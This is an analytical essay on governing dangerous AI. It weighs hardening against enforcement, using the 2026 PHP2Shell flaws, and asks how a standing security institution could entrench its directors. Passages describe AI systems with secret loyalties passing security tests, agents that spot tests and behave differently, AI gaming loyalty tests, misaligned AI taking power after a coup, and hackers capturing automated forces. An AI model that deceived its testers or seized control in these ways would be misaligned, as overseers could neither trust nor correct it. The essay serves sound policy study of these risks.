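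By November the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers run, had received more than a thousand fixes in a single month. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, still warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He said AI lets attackers find and exploit old weaknesses, tolerated for too long, on a scale that used to be unimaginable. Three weeks later the agency said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), and none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new.

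This is mildly encouraging for the long run. If most of the trouble comes from old flaws, defenders can work through the backlog, and every repair is permanent once people install it. Attackers may be winning only because they can start sooner. But AI also writes a great deal of new code, and it is uncertain whether it adds flaws more slowly than it removes them.

### Defence without orders

In October 2026, many people had to defend themselves at once. On the 21st, the developers of PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of a server without a password. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that, according to OpenAI, advanced AI found them before attackers did.

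*PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the software flaws had existed for years. AI helped researchers turn them into working attacks, then helped defenders test the repairs. Website operators around the world, including government agencies and media organisations, took services offline as a precaution while they prepared updates, although there was no world authority to order them to do so.

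The margin was narrow. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, notes that several security companies saw attempts to use the flaws before the repairs came out. Repairs also protect only the owners who install them, and Sandle (2026), in *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity’s new AI paradox*, concludes that finding flaws is becoming easier than fixing them. Yet by December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry had overreacted, which suggests that most of the feared damage didn't happen.

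The PHP repair is good evidence that hardening can do without coercion, since thousands of separate organisations defended themselves quickly with AI's help and no central authority forced them. They did it because the owner of a hacked website suffers most of the damage. By contrast, a developer who is about to build a dangerous AI would give up a great deal by stopping, and the benefit would go mainly to everybody else. The repair is therefore very little evidence that reckless developers would restrain themselves.

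Some hardening is already compulsory. The American cybersecurity agency CISA orders federal agencies to fix known flaws by set dates, and Britain's NIS Regulations of 2018 impose security duties on health services, among others. But much of it is still only advised. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Many will presumably be slower, and a government that sees the same hospitals hacked every month may eventually turn more of its advice into orders.

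Hardening can also concentrate power without coercing anyone. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes a programme called Daybreak, in which OpenAI gives approved security professionals models with fewer restrictions. In testing, one of these models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%. This is a sensible way to give defenders a head start, but it lets a company decide who counts as a defender. A firm that OpenAI turns away has to protect its customers with a much weaker tool, unless a competitor offers it a similar model.

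### How far detection can go by consent

Companies that sell access to AI already watch their customers for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI explains in *path to astra* that its model refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts it judges to be higher risk, and that it has given its monitoring systems more context on those users. Customers accept this as a condition of using the service, and the worst the company can do by itself is cut them off.

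Dangerous users can avoid a company's monitoring by going elsewhere. The NCSC attributes the autumn's rise in attacks partly to cheap, capable open models, which people can run on their own computers, and to resellers who provide illegal access to commercial ones. Monitoring catches people who use a company's service openly, but the most dangerous users have the strongest reason not to. Finding them requires inspecting chips, data centres or laboratories, whose owners may refuse.

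Drexler's idea of surveillance is less intrusive than the word suggests. To put an upper limit on the harm someone could do, inspectors might count chips or measure a building's electricity use without reading anybody's messages. Many bodies could share this work, and most chip owners might agree to be monitored in return for some benefit, such as the right to buy more chips.

Some owners may still refuse inspection. If inspectors can't see inside a building, the only safe upper estimate of its computing power is a high one, so an owner who refuses looks dangerous even if the building holds only old computers. Somebody then has to decide whether to enter without consent. Detection can rely on consent for nearly everyone and still need force for the few who refuse. A dangerous project would very likely be among them and, unlike a hospital with old software, might be enough on its own to cause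 a catastrophe.

### The first steps towards enforcement

The United States moved towards enforcement during 2026 without creating a new institution to do it. An executive order in June proposed that companies voluntarily let the government examine their strongest models before release, and it expressly did not require a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice.

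A personal blog post, *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026), described the withdrawal as AI's entry into counter-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous weapons from spreading. The comparison seems apt because an existing office used existing powers to stop a company from supplying something, and it needed no AI services.

The case offers evidence both for and against the second premise. The withdrawal lasted nineteen days, so a particular act of enforcement need not be permanent. But the government's ability to order another withdrawal didn't end on 1 July, and companies now know that it is willing to do so. The same was true of a decisive act, which can be over while the people behind it remain able to repeat it.

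The case also shows how little one country's enforcement covers. A government can make a company under its jurisdiction withdraw a model from sale, but it can't recall an open model that people all over the world have already copied. Controlling those copies would take the cooperation of many governments or the ability to act inside countries that refuse to cooperate. The second premise is mostly about the ability to act inside those countries, and the US government has shown nothing like it.

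### Spreading the work over many institutions

Critch hopes to get the protection without giving the job to any one body. In his example of an "AI immune system", the whole internet becomes much more secure, including satellites and household devices. A worldwide network of emitters uses electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal process rather than a pivotal act if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it.

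He thinks the process is safer because it can happen piece by piece and wouldn't create the same fear between laboratories and armed forces. He admits that it would take an enormous amount of coordination and doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

Yudkowsky replied that this is not an ordinary measure either. He asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AIs would have to rewrite every system to make it provably impossible to hack, even through quirks of the memory chips. He also asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused, including whether AI drones would kill their leaders. He wrote that he had used "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that vague plans only sound less frightening.

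Critch and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different things, because the immune system combines hardening with forcible prevention. Critch's case for spreading the work over many institutions is convincing for hardening, and that is more or less how PHP was hardened. Yudkowsky's questions are about forcibly stopping the emitters, and they are hard to answer.

However, he seems too quick to assume a single world dictatorship. Each state could control the emitters on its own territory, as it controls its own police, and then nobody would have decisive power. This would deal with criminals, careless companies and AIs that had escaped from their owners. It would fail when a state was running the dangerous project itself, because that state wouldn't switch off its own machines. Unless other states may then fire into its territory, which requires the ability to overpower it, the system wouldn't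 cover the best-funded projects. A coalition could hold this ability jointly, so it need not belong to one body, but the coalition would have to be stronger than any state it might need to stop.

Critch wants humanity, but not AI companies, to have the power to destroy AI hardware in emergencies, such as when an AGI has leaked onto the internet or a country is developing one unsafely. The means could also include pulse weapons. Yudkowsky called the idea "obviously impossible in real life" and challenged him to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be vastly simpler.

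In June 2026, a government restrained one of its own leading AI companies when there was a great deal of money in AI, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of that challenge. But restraining a domestic company is much easier than getting rival governments to agree on a shared weapon, which Critch's proposal requires. An emergency weapon would also give its holders a lasting ability to coerce, even if they didn't use it for thirty years, because what matters by Pettit's standard is whether anyone can stop them from using it.

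People who debated Critch's post disagreed most about how quickly AI would change the world. One participant, who expected sudden change, estimated that if the future is saved, there is a 2–5% chance that a distributed process saves it. Another, who expected smoother change, gave planned pivotal acts about the same chance. Neither estimate rests on evidence about institutions. If AI becomes dangerous over a few months, several states won't have time to build defences together, and enforcement will fall to whoever is capable of it at the time.

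The participant who favoured acts also warned that a "safer" plan can mean one less likely to cause harm itself or one less likely to be followed by harm. American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more damage. Similarly, a mild defence spread over many institutions might never oppress anyone and still fail to prevent a catastrophe.

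### When enforcement would no longer be necessary

Enforcement and hardening can partly replace each other, and a little arithmetic gives an idea of how far. Let n be the number of times a year that, without enforcement, an AI would attempt catastrophic harm, whether by itself or on somebody's orders. Let p be the chance that such an attempt gets past the hardening. As long as the result is small, the yearly risk is about n × p. If r is the yearly risk that people will accept, enforcement has to prevent at least this share of the attempts:

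1 − r/(n × p)

When n × p is no greater than r, the share is zero or less and enforcement has nothing left to do.

Suppose there would be five attempts a year and people will accept a yearly risk of 0.1%. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Attempts that hardening stops | Yearly risk without enforcement | Share of attempts that enforcement must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 41% | 99.8% |
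| 99% | about 5% | 98% |
| 99.9% | about 0.5% | 80% |
| 99.98% | about 0.1% | None |

Hardening that stops 99% of attempts would be a remarkable achievement, but it would hardly reduce the need for enforcement. Most of that need disappears only as the share stopped rises from 99.9% to 99.98%. Defenders could therefore make great progress with hardening for a long time and still need nearly as much inspection.

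The real figures would be harder to meet in some respects. The number of attempts would probably rise as computing becomes cheaper, and at a hundred attempts a year, hardening would have to stop all but one in 100,000. The attempts also wouldn't be independent, because a single undiscovered flaw in software that most of the world uses could let them all through, as the PHP flaws might have done. Hardening also has to cover biology and physical infrastructure as well as computers, but nearly all the evidence from 2026 is about computers.

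The number of attempts can also fall without force. If safe methods of building AI become as cheap and effective as dangerous ones, few developers will have a reason to use the dangerous ones, and most of those who still do will be malicious rather than careless. This would greatly reduce the number of attempts, but probably not to zero, because some people want to cause mass deaths.

A large enough lead for well-behaved AI would reduce p. The defenders' systems could then find flaws, detect diseases and block attacks much faster than any newcomer could invent new attacks, which would address Byrnes's worry that attack is easier than defence. But whoever controlled those systems might hold decisive power even after inspections had ended. Many separate owners with comparable AI could provide the same protection without concentrating power in this way, if their systems cooperated on defence.

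Somebody also has to know when n × p has become small enough. The number of attempts is hard to estimate while enforcement is preventing them, because the inspectors can't easily tell whether the world would stay safe without them. They could find out by relaxing the rules gradually, starting with the least dangerous kinds of research, and watching what people do. This only works if detection continues after forcible prevention ends, possibly for many years.

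## How a standing security institution can entrench whoever directs it

The directors of an institution that watches for dangerous AI for thirty years have that long to make themselves impossible to remove. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers a world where technology, at some level of development, almost certainly devastates civilisation by default. He writes in the abstract that making such a world safe in general would take much stronger preventive policing and global governance.

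The argument's third premise is that a lasting ability to coerce entrenches power more than a finished act does. That ability entrenches power only if something also stops people from taking it away, since voters regularly dismiss governments that command large police forces. In the simple model, such an obstacle is represented by a higher yearly rate of capture, a lower yearly rate of lawful closure, or both.

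### Enforcers that don't refuse

Even a dictator depends on people to run the state and put down uprisings, and those people could change sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a dictator could escape this dependence by building an army and police force of drones and robots that follow every order. Many rebellions succeed because soldiers join in or stand aside. Obedient machines would do neither, so rebels would have to defeat them.

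In *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They stress three risk factors. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties, and these systems would pass security tests and later help carry out a coup. A few people could gain exclusive access to the strongest AI for planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons.

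A standing security institution would probably automate most of its inspections and patrols, and the machines would take orders from its director. The engineers who built the machines could secretly make them loyal to themselves instead. The institution would also likely have exclusive access to the most dangerous AI, because it exists to stop other people from having it. An outsider might also capture the institution by hacking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyber-attack can give the attacker control of an automated army, whereas other kinds of attack only disable it.

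The more people an unlawful order depends on, the more likely it is that someone will stop it. Suppose an order needs 1,000 officers, and each has a 1% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, the order has about a one in 23,000 chance of going through. If 1,000 copies of one AI model do the work instead, they will most likely all obey or all refuse, so the order has a 99% chance of going through. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so the true difference is smaller.

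In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that AI agents which make and apply the law will probably run on a handful of underlying models and share their quirks, so he expects even agents with different jobs to behave alike. That similarity could also protect the public, since a model that reliably refused unlawful orders would refuse them everywhere.

One commenter on the coup report argued that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use humans to control it at the same time, so a misaligned AI could very easily take power for itself. A prudent director would therefore keep some human staff who could stop the machines, and these people could also refuse the director's orders. But not every director is prudent, and a coup that failed in this way would leave an AI in charge rather than an elected government.

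Human staff can also be a weaker check than they appear. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems from countries as different as the United States and China. One is Lavender, which the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The army said that analysts verified whether each target met the criteria in international law and its own directives. According to investigative reports, analysts spent only 20 seconds checking that the target was male. An analyst who does only that check can still refuse to approve a target, but has almost no information to justify refusing.

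### Deciding who is dangerous

A security institution has to decide who is dangerous, and its best-informed critics will tend to look dangerous. Someone who can show that the institution's AI is unsafe, or that its inspectors have spared a friend's laboratory, probably understands advanced AI, has access to a lot of computing power and knows how the inspections work. A director who wants to silence this person can cite those facts as signs of a threat, with little need to fabricate evidence.

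Ordinary detection errors make it easier for a director to target critics. Suppose the institution watches a million researchers and engineers, of whom 20 are plotting something terrible, and its detection system wrongly flags 1% of the innocent. Its list then has about 10,000 innocent people and at most 20 guilty ones. The institution can't investigate them all thoroughly, so someone has to choose whom to investigate. If the director chooses the critics on the list, each of them will have a flag on file that the system really produced.

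Governments have already turned security and administrative systems against political opponents. Officials introduced Sfera, the Moscow metro's facial-recognition payment system, as a way to speed up payment. Sania and colleagues report that by 2022 the authorities had used it to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Many former protesters also said that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had begun. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data restricts how organisations handle such data but exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement.

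Democracies have a milder version of the problem. In Britain, independent auditors found that police using facial-recognition vans had wide freedom to decide what use was proportionate. American police have to log a reason when they search number-plate records from Flock Safety, a private company with cameras in more than 6,000 cities, but investigators found that the reasons are often too vague to audit.

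Officials have formally shut down only one of the six systems, SlimmeCheck, which the city of Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud and dropped after a series of audits for bias. The public also had more information about SlimmeCheck's design than about that of any other system. The Israeli army may have stopped using Lavender, though nobody has confirmed this, and the other four are expanding.

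Six cases are too few to estimate a yearly rate of capture. Sania, Ziosi and Barez looked for features that help authoritarian practices and left the features that counter them for later work. Russia was an autocracy before Sfera, so the system helped rulers who were already entrenched. The cases do show that a tool for one purpose can later be used to watch opponents, and that this doesn't require very advanced AI.

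A director has less room to misuse the institution's powers if the law describes the danger narrowly. An inspector who may only count chips has fewer excuses to arrest a journalist than one who may act against any "threat to AI security". But algorithms improve, so a chip limit that is safe this year may be too high in five years. Somebody must be able to tighten the rules, probably quickly, and that restores some of the discretion the narrow law removed.

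### When nobody else may have the means

Most regimes that wanted to last forever have failed, often because of people they didn't control. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* cites Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which foreign armies ended after twelve years. Outsiders can also weaken a regime just by living better. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

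A worldwide institution with a monopoly on powerful AI would have no such outsiders. Nobody could lawfully build anything strong enough to challenge it, and nobody could point to a country that managed without it. Its leaders would still grow old, and Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But ageing may matter less than one would expect, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggests that without it the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

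*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman) argues that a dominant institution could stay dominant with fairly limited surveillance. It would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating an institution of similar strength, or leaving to settle unclaimed parts of space. It might also have to suppress certain ideas, but probably not if its AI supporters were truly loyal, because disaffected citizens couldn't threaten it.

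A security institution would do much of this anyway. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that any civilisation wanting to avoid imminent destruction would have to control world-destroying weapons, so these controls would be needed even without lock-in. This seems to me the best argument for the third premise, because once people have built protection against dangerous AI, its director needs little extra equipment to prevent a challenge.

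An enforcer may be harder to restrain if it has the AI that it forbids to everyone else. An inspectorate that verifies a ban, and obeys it, can't overpower the states that fund it. If it abuses its position, they can cut its budget, expel its inspectors or send in troops. An enforcer with the only superhuman AI may be able to resist all of these measures. It may still be vulnerable to hackers, which is the main uncertainty that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention here. They suggest that some attacks might do worldwide damage only where power is centralised.

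### Laws that nobody can break

Police and inspectors catch only some offenders because they have limited time and staff. Kolt argues that AI agents could make "perfect enforcement" possible, with officials detecting and punishing even the smallest offence. People could then no longer resist an unjust law by disobeying it. Those who wanted to challenge a law in court might also face penalties before they could make their case.

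A ban on an AI research technique would be hard to challenge, partly because perfect enforcement would prevent researchers from gathering evidence against it. If the technique were harmless, researchers could show this by using it, but nobody would be able to. The institution could then cite its spotless record as evidence that the ban works, and critics would have no evidence to the contrary.

Kolt also worries that AI agents might change the rules faster than people can learn them, or adapt them to each case, which he regards as arbitrary power and not really law. An AI that helps write the rules for AI could also make them lenient towards itself. He notes that Anthropic credits several of its Claude models as co-authors of the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour. People invited those models to help, and an inspectorate might likewise let its AI draft the standards that its own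 machines have to meet.

These worries are much weaker for a ban on building something that could kill everyone. The public would want near-perfect enforcement, because a single violation might be enough to do it. People also change many laws without breaking them first. In his 1869 inaugural address, US President Ulysses Grant said he knew of no better way to get bad laws repealed than to enforce them strictly, and a ban that inconvenienced every laboratory equally might lose support quickly. But strict enforcement leads to repeal only if the people it inconveniences can still speak, organise, go to court and vote. Perfect enforcement could well entrench someone if it extended to limits on criticism, but not if it covered only a narrow ban.

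### How to keep an institution's goals fixed

Directors can lose control without a rebellion if the goals of their successors or machines gradually diverge from their own. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution might prevent this.

Suppose the founders want to ban unapproved superintelligence permanently. They train an AI to understand the ban and discuss difficult cases with it at length. Then they store copies in many places, with error correction to keep the files intact. Forty years later, somebody builds a computer from living neurons, and nobody knows whether the ban covers it. The institution starts several fresh copies of the original AI, which have had no chance to change their minds. Its staff present the details of the case to each copy in a different order, and some copies advise on how to brief the others. The copies then compare their views and decide.

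MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

The AI systems that do the everyday work have to learn, and learning might change their goals. Systems with short tasks can be reset often to a tested state. A system that needs long experience, such as one doing engineering research, can work under copies that spend much less time on the subject and must approve each new design. Other systems test it in simulated crises and, if the technology allows, inspect its internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

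Voting among several AI systems guards against random drift. If five systems each have an independent 5% chance of drifting, the chance that at least three have drifted is about 0.12%. But the systems are much alike, so an argument that persuades one may persuade them all. If an argument keeps causing trouble, a cautious institution can refuse to consider it and use simpler AI systems to recognise and filter it out. In the extreme, the institution could stop all philosophical or technological progress.

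What the institution entrenches depends on the goal stored in it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's examples of such goals include making decisions democratically, banning certain weapons, revering a particular religion, and always doing what some group of people would have wanted. A ban entrenches a rule, while an instruction to obey the director entrenches a person, and perhaps that person's wishes after death.

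Surveillance could be far more thorough than the institution needs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider assigning one AI to watch each person all the time. In 2022, eight A100 chips, which together probably had at least the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost around $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A 6-fold fall would bring the annual cost to about $117 trillion, still more than the world's output, while a 300-fold fall would bring it to $2.3 trillion, roughly what governments spent on their armed forces in 2022.

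### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

Leaders would not need all these tools at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity," in which leaders use ten fairly secure years to obtain another twenty, and then another forty. They can also lock in more over time, starting with their own positions and later adding particular laws.

The leaders don't need to plan this from the start. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that they can spread the cost over time, wait for better technology and decide later what to make permanent. MacAskill adds that power is useful for protecting almost anything a person values. Even well-meaning leaders might think it reckless to leave an opening for a future fascist regime.

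Longer and longer terms don't by themselves make power permanent. In the illustrative table below, the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power during the first period. In one column, the risk stays at 10% for every later period, and in the other it halves each time.

| Period | Length in years | Years since the start | Still in power, constant risk | Still in power, halving risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
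| 1 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 81% | 86% |
| 3 | 40 | 70 | 73% | 83% |
| 4 | 80 | 150 | 66% | 82% |
| 10 | 5,120 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |

If the risk of losing power is the same in every period, the leaders may last for thousands of years, but somebody eventually removes them. If the risk halves each period, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. In that case, more than half of the total chance of removing them falls in the first ten years, so checks that start working in year fifteen would come too late to do much.

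A standing security institution would give its leaders a head start in entrenching themselves. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions central enforcement of international agreements and continuous vetting of the AI systems governments rely on as two large fixed costs of making society more stable. Once both are in place, making society much more stable might cost little more. A standing apparatus would already have set up both, for good reasons and with public money.

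The sequence of ten, twenty and forty years is an illustration, not a forecast. Plenty of leaders have used their first decade to prepare for a second and lost power anyway. A group that kept its AI after a decisive act could follow the same path, since it needs only a first decade without a serious challenger. It would have to build the surveillance itself, but nobody would have set up courts or a parliament to supervise it.

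### The need for reliably loyal AI

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution could remain stable for millions of years, but they don't claim that one probably will. They assume that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance, wants to keep that dominance, and can make as many reliably aligned AI systems as it likes. They are most confident about storing information and fending off challengers, and less sure about giving AI the right goals and keeping those goals from changing.

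They do think the institution would face an easier version of the alignment problem than AI developers do now. It would need AI of only roughly human ability, and it could tolerate AI whose goals were only approximately right. It could also use slow and expensive methods, because it would have banned any competitors.

Even this easier problem is hard. Kolt points out that developers already struggle to get AI agents to follow users' instructions reliably. He thinks it would be harder still to build agents that regard the law as binding and don't merely behave lawfully. Agents also tend to find shortcuts that satisfy whatever developers measure without achieving the actual goal. An agent trained until it passed every test of loyalty might therefore have learned little beyond how to pass those tests.

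An institution meant to last for centuries would need its machines to stay loyal in situations nobody imagined when training them. Testing might not reveal a failure in time, because AI agents often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, as Kolt notes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that testers at least as capable as the system under test would notice any clues that might give a test away. This is plausible for an institution that has stopped improving its AI, but much less so for one that must stay ahead of rivals.

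So a director in 2026 could not safely rely on AI guards for a thousand years, and probably not even for ten. This makes permanent rule by a person less likely for now. It isn't very reassuring, because machines that stop obeying the director won't necessarily obey the public. The decisive act has the same weakness, since it also depends on a very powerful AI doing what its operators intend.

### Preserving a liberal constitution

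The same methods could protect people from a director. An institution could give its AI enforcers the goal of upholding a constitution, including its elections, and of refusing orders from anyone who has lost an election. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think some stability may be necessary to permanently prevent anyone from locking in bad values. Surveillance could also help by exposing a group plotting a coup.

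AI enforcement might also ease the commitment problem, which makes a powerful group's promise to step down hard to believe. MacAskill describes two countries that sign a treaty, where each can verify that all of the other's military and police AI will obey it. The founders of a security institution might use the same method to bind it to share power or close. A group planning a decisive act could bind itself this way too, if it let outsiders examine its AI beforehand.

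A constitution can preserve the mistakes of the people who wrote it. James Madison owned slaves all his life, so deferring to his view of liberty in 1860 would have meant deferring to a slaveholder. The American constitution could survive such mistakes because people were able to amend it, although it barred amendments affecting the slave trade until 1808. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an AI-enforced treaty could likewise persist after both sides had come to regret it. Allowing amendments avoids this, but it gives control of the institution to whoever controls the amendment process.

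### A permanent option to act

A standing apparatus that can overpower any state could carry out a decisive act at any time, and it would be unusually well prepared to do so. For example, a group that wanted to destroy the world's advanced chips would first have to find them, but an inspectorate that had registered every one would already have a list. Its director could disable every chip except the inspectorate's own.

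A standing AI security apparatus would outlast whatever power a group kept after a single decisive act. The group's AI would become outdated, its members would retire, and rivals might recover. The apparatus would replace its equipment and staff every year at taxpayers' expense.

Suppose a new director takes over every five years, and each has a 2% chance of using the apparatus to seize lasting power. Over fifty years, the chance that at least one does so is about 18%, close to the 20% risk from a single group with an 80% chance of giving up its power. To keep the overall risk about the same, each of the ten directors therefore has to be about a tenth as likely as the group to hold on to power. The job may attract people who want it for the wrong reasons, but somebody else chooses the director and can look into a candidate's past, whereas the people behind a unilateral act choose themselves.

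When the apparatus is this strong, the two proposals differ much less. Both give someone decisive power and depend on that person not keeping it. The apparatus repeats this risk with every new director, as the third premise suggests, but checks from courts, voters and rival states can also be in place before the first director takes office.

Nobody in a security apparatus can carry out a decisive act if international inspectors only count chips and each country's own police deal with offenders. Such an apparatus could run for a century and still leave less lasting power behind than a group that acted once and kept its machine. But it couldn't stop a powerful state that refused to cooperate, and stopping such a state is the main reason to want decisive power.

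## Which limits keep a standing institution removable

A security institution strong enough to stop a powerful state might ignore an order to close, so it needs limits that take effect before its director has a reason to resist them.

Six limits seem worth considering. The institution's founders could make it expire unless somebody renews it, or require several bodies to agree before it acts. They could cap what it is able to do, open it to outside inspectors, or give it AI that refuses unlawful orders. They could also prepare a procedure for closing it and test that procedure regularly.

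### Expiry, when the holder can renew

With an expiry date, an institution's supporters need a majority to keep it open, rather than its critics needing one to close it. Roman dictators, for example, had a six-month limit. But an expiry date does little if the people who hold the power can also extend it.

In 1973 a US Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. Becky Little recounts on the History channel's website how this led Congress to pass the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that under the act, presidents must declare an emergency publicly, it lapses after a year by default, and Congress can overturn it. Declaring an emergency gives the president special powers scattered across many other laws.

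A president can renew an emergency just by publishing a notice each year. Congress could originally end one by a majority vote of both houses, but since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling it has in effect needed a law, which the president can veto. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Donald Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, and he vetoed the measure both times. The statute notes in CounselStack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies* show that Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency by law in April 2023. But President Biden signed that law, and he had planned to end the emergency a month later anyway.

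Presidents have declared more than 80 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act, and roughly half are still in force. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* gives the history of each. Of the first 33, which date from November 1979 to September 2001, presidents had revoked 22 by mid-2026, nine were still in force, and one had expired. Nobody seems to have ended or renewed the remaining one, from 1980.

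The oldest emergency, which blocks Iranian government property, dates from the 1979 hostage crisis. The one that expired concerned Russian uranium, and the president had already declared a new emergency that protected the same property. Another emergency, on Iran, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but the president then renewed it and it is still in force.

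Leaving out the unclear case from 1980, these emergencies lasted about 436 years in total and 23 of them ended, or about 5% a year, which is also the closure rate assumed in the simple model. But the rate was about 10% a year during an emergency's first five years and about 3% a year after that. The ones that lasted may have concerned more stubborn problems, or people may stop objecting to a power once they are used to it. The 5% also overstates how often emergency powers really ended, because five of the 23 emergencies were replaced by another on much the same subject. And ending an emergency is easier than closing a security institution in one respect, because the president doesn't have to dismiss thousands of armed staff.

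### Expiry, when somebody else must renew

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a stricter expiry date, because the agencies that use it need Congress to renew it. It lets them collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) traces it back to a 2007 law that Congress wrote to last 180 days. Congress has put an expiry date in every version since. The table leaves out a stopgap of a few weeks in the winter of 2017–18.

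| When Congress acted | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| July 2008 | End of 2012 |
| December 2012 | End of 2017 |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 |
| December 2023 | 19 April 2024 |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 |
| April 2026 | 30 April 2026 |
| 30 April 2026 | 12 June 2026 |

The law's extensions have become much shorter, whereas leaders who entrench themselves turn ten secure years into twenty and then forty. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in April 2026 the House passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up and Congress extended the law by only a few weeks. The law has since lapsed.

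Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Democratic support for renewal collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to lead the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Distrust of the person who would hold the power seems to have contributed to legislators' refusal to renew it, which is more or less how an expiry date ought to work.

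The surveillance continued anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), orders already issued under the law stay valid until they expire, and the surveillance court had reportedly approved another year in March. The agencies can therefore continue the surveillance until 17 March 2027. Two senior senators also urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap.

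In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to do so through the annual defence bill, before a new Democratic majority that would probably reform the law takes office. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that on 18 November it was still unsettled whether the bill would include the law. It also cites a government statement that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence brief relies on information from this surveillance. It is hard to refuse to renew something so useful, and it would be harder if legislators thought a lapse might let somebody build an AI that kills everyone.

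The fallback makes a lapse easier to accept. Once the remaining orders run out, the agencies can still ask the court for an order against an individual target if they can show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Similarly, if an AI security institution's mandate lapsed, it could lose its right to raid laboratories but keep its right to count chips. Voters might then be willing to let the power to raid lapse.

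### Emergency powers and democratic decline

Temporary powers can do lasting damage even when they end on time. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), their article in Good Authority, describes the method and gives an earlier estimate of 59%. They combined records of declared emergencies with democracy ratings based on the judgements of more than 3,000 experts, and controlled for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. The ratings showed 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy went on to collapse in 86% of cases.

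The 75% is a relative increase. A democracy with a 2% chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year would have a 3.5% chance under an emergency. If an institution's yearly risk of capture rose by the same proportion, from 1% to 1.75%, its risk over fifty years without lawful closure would rise from 39% to 58%. This calculation only gives a sense of scale, because an eroding democracy differs from a captured inspectorate.

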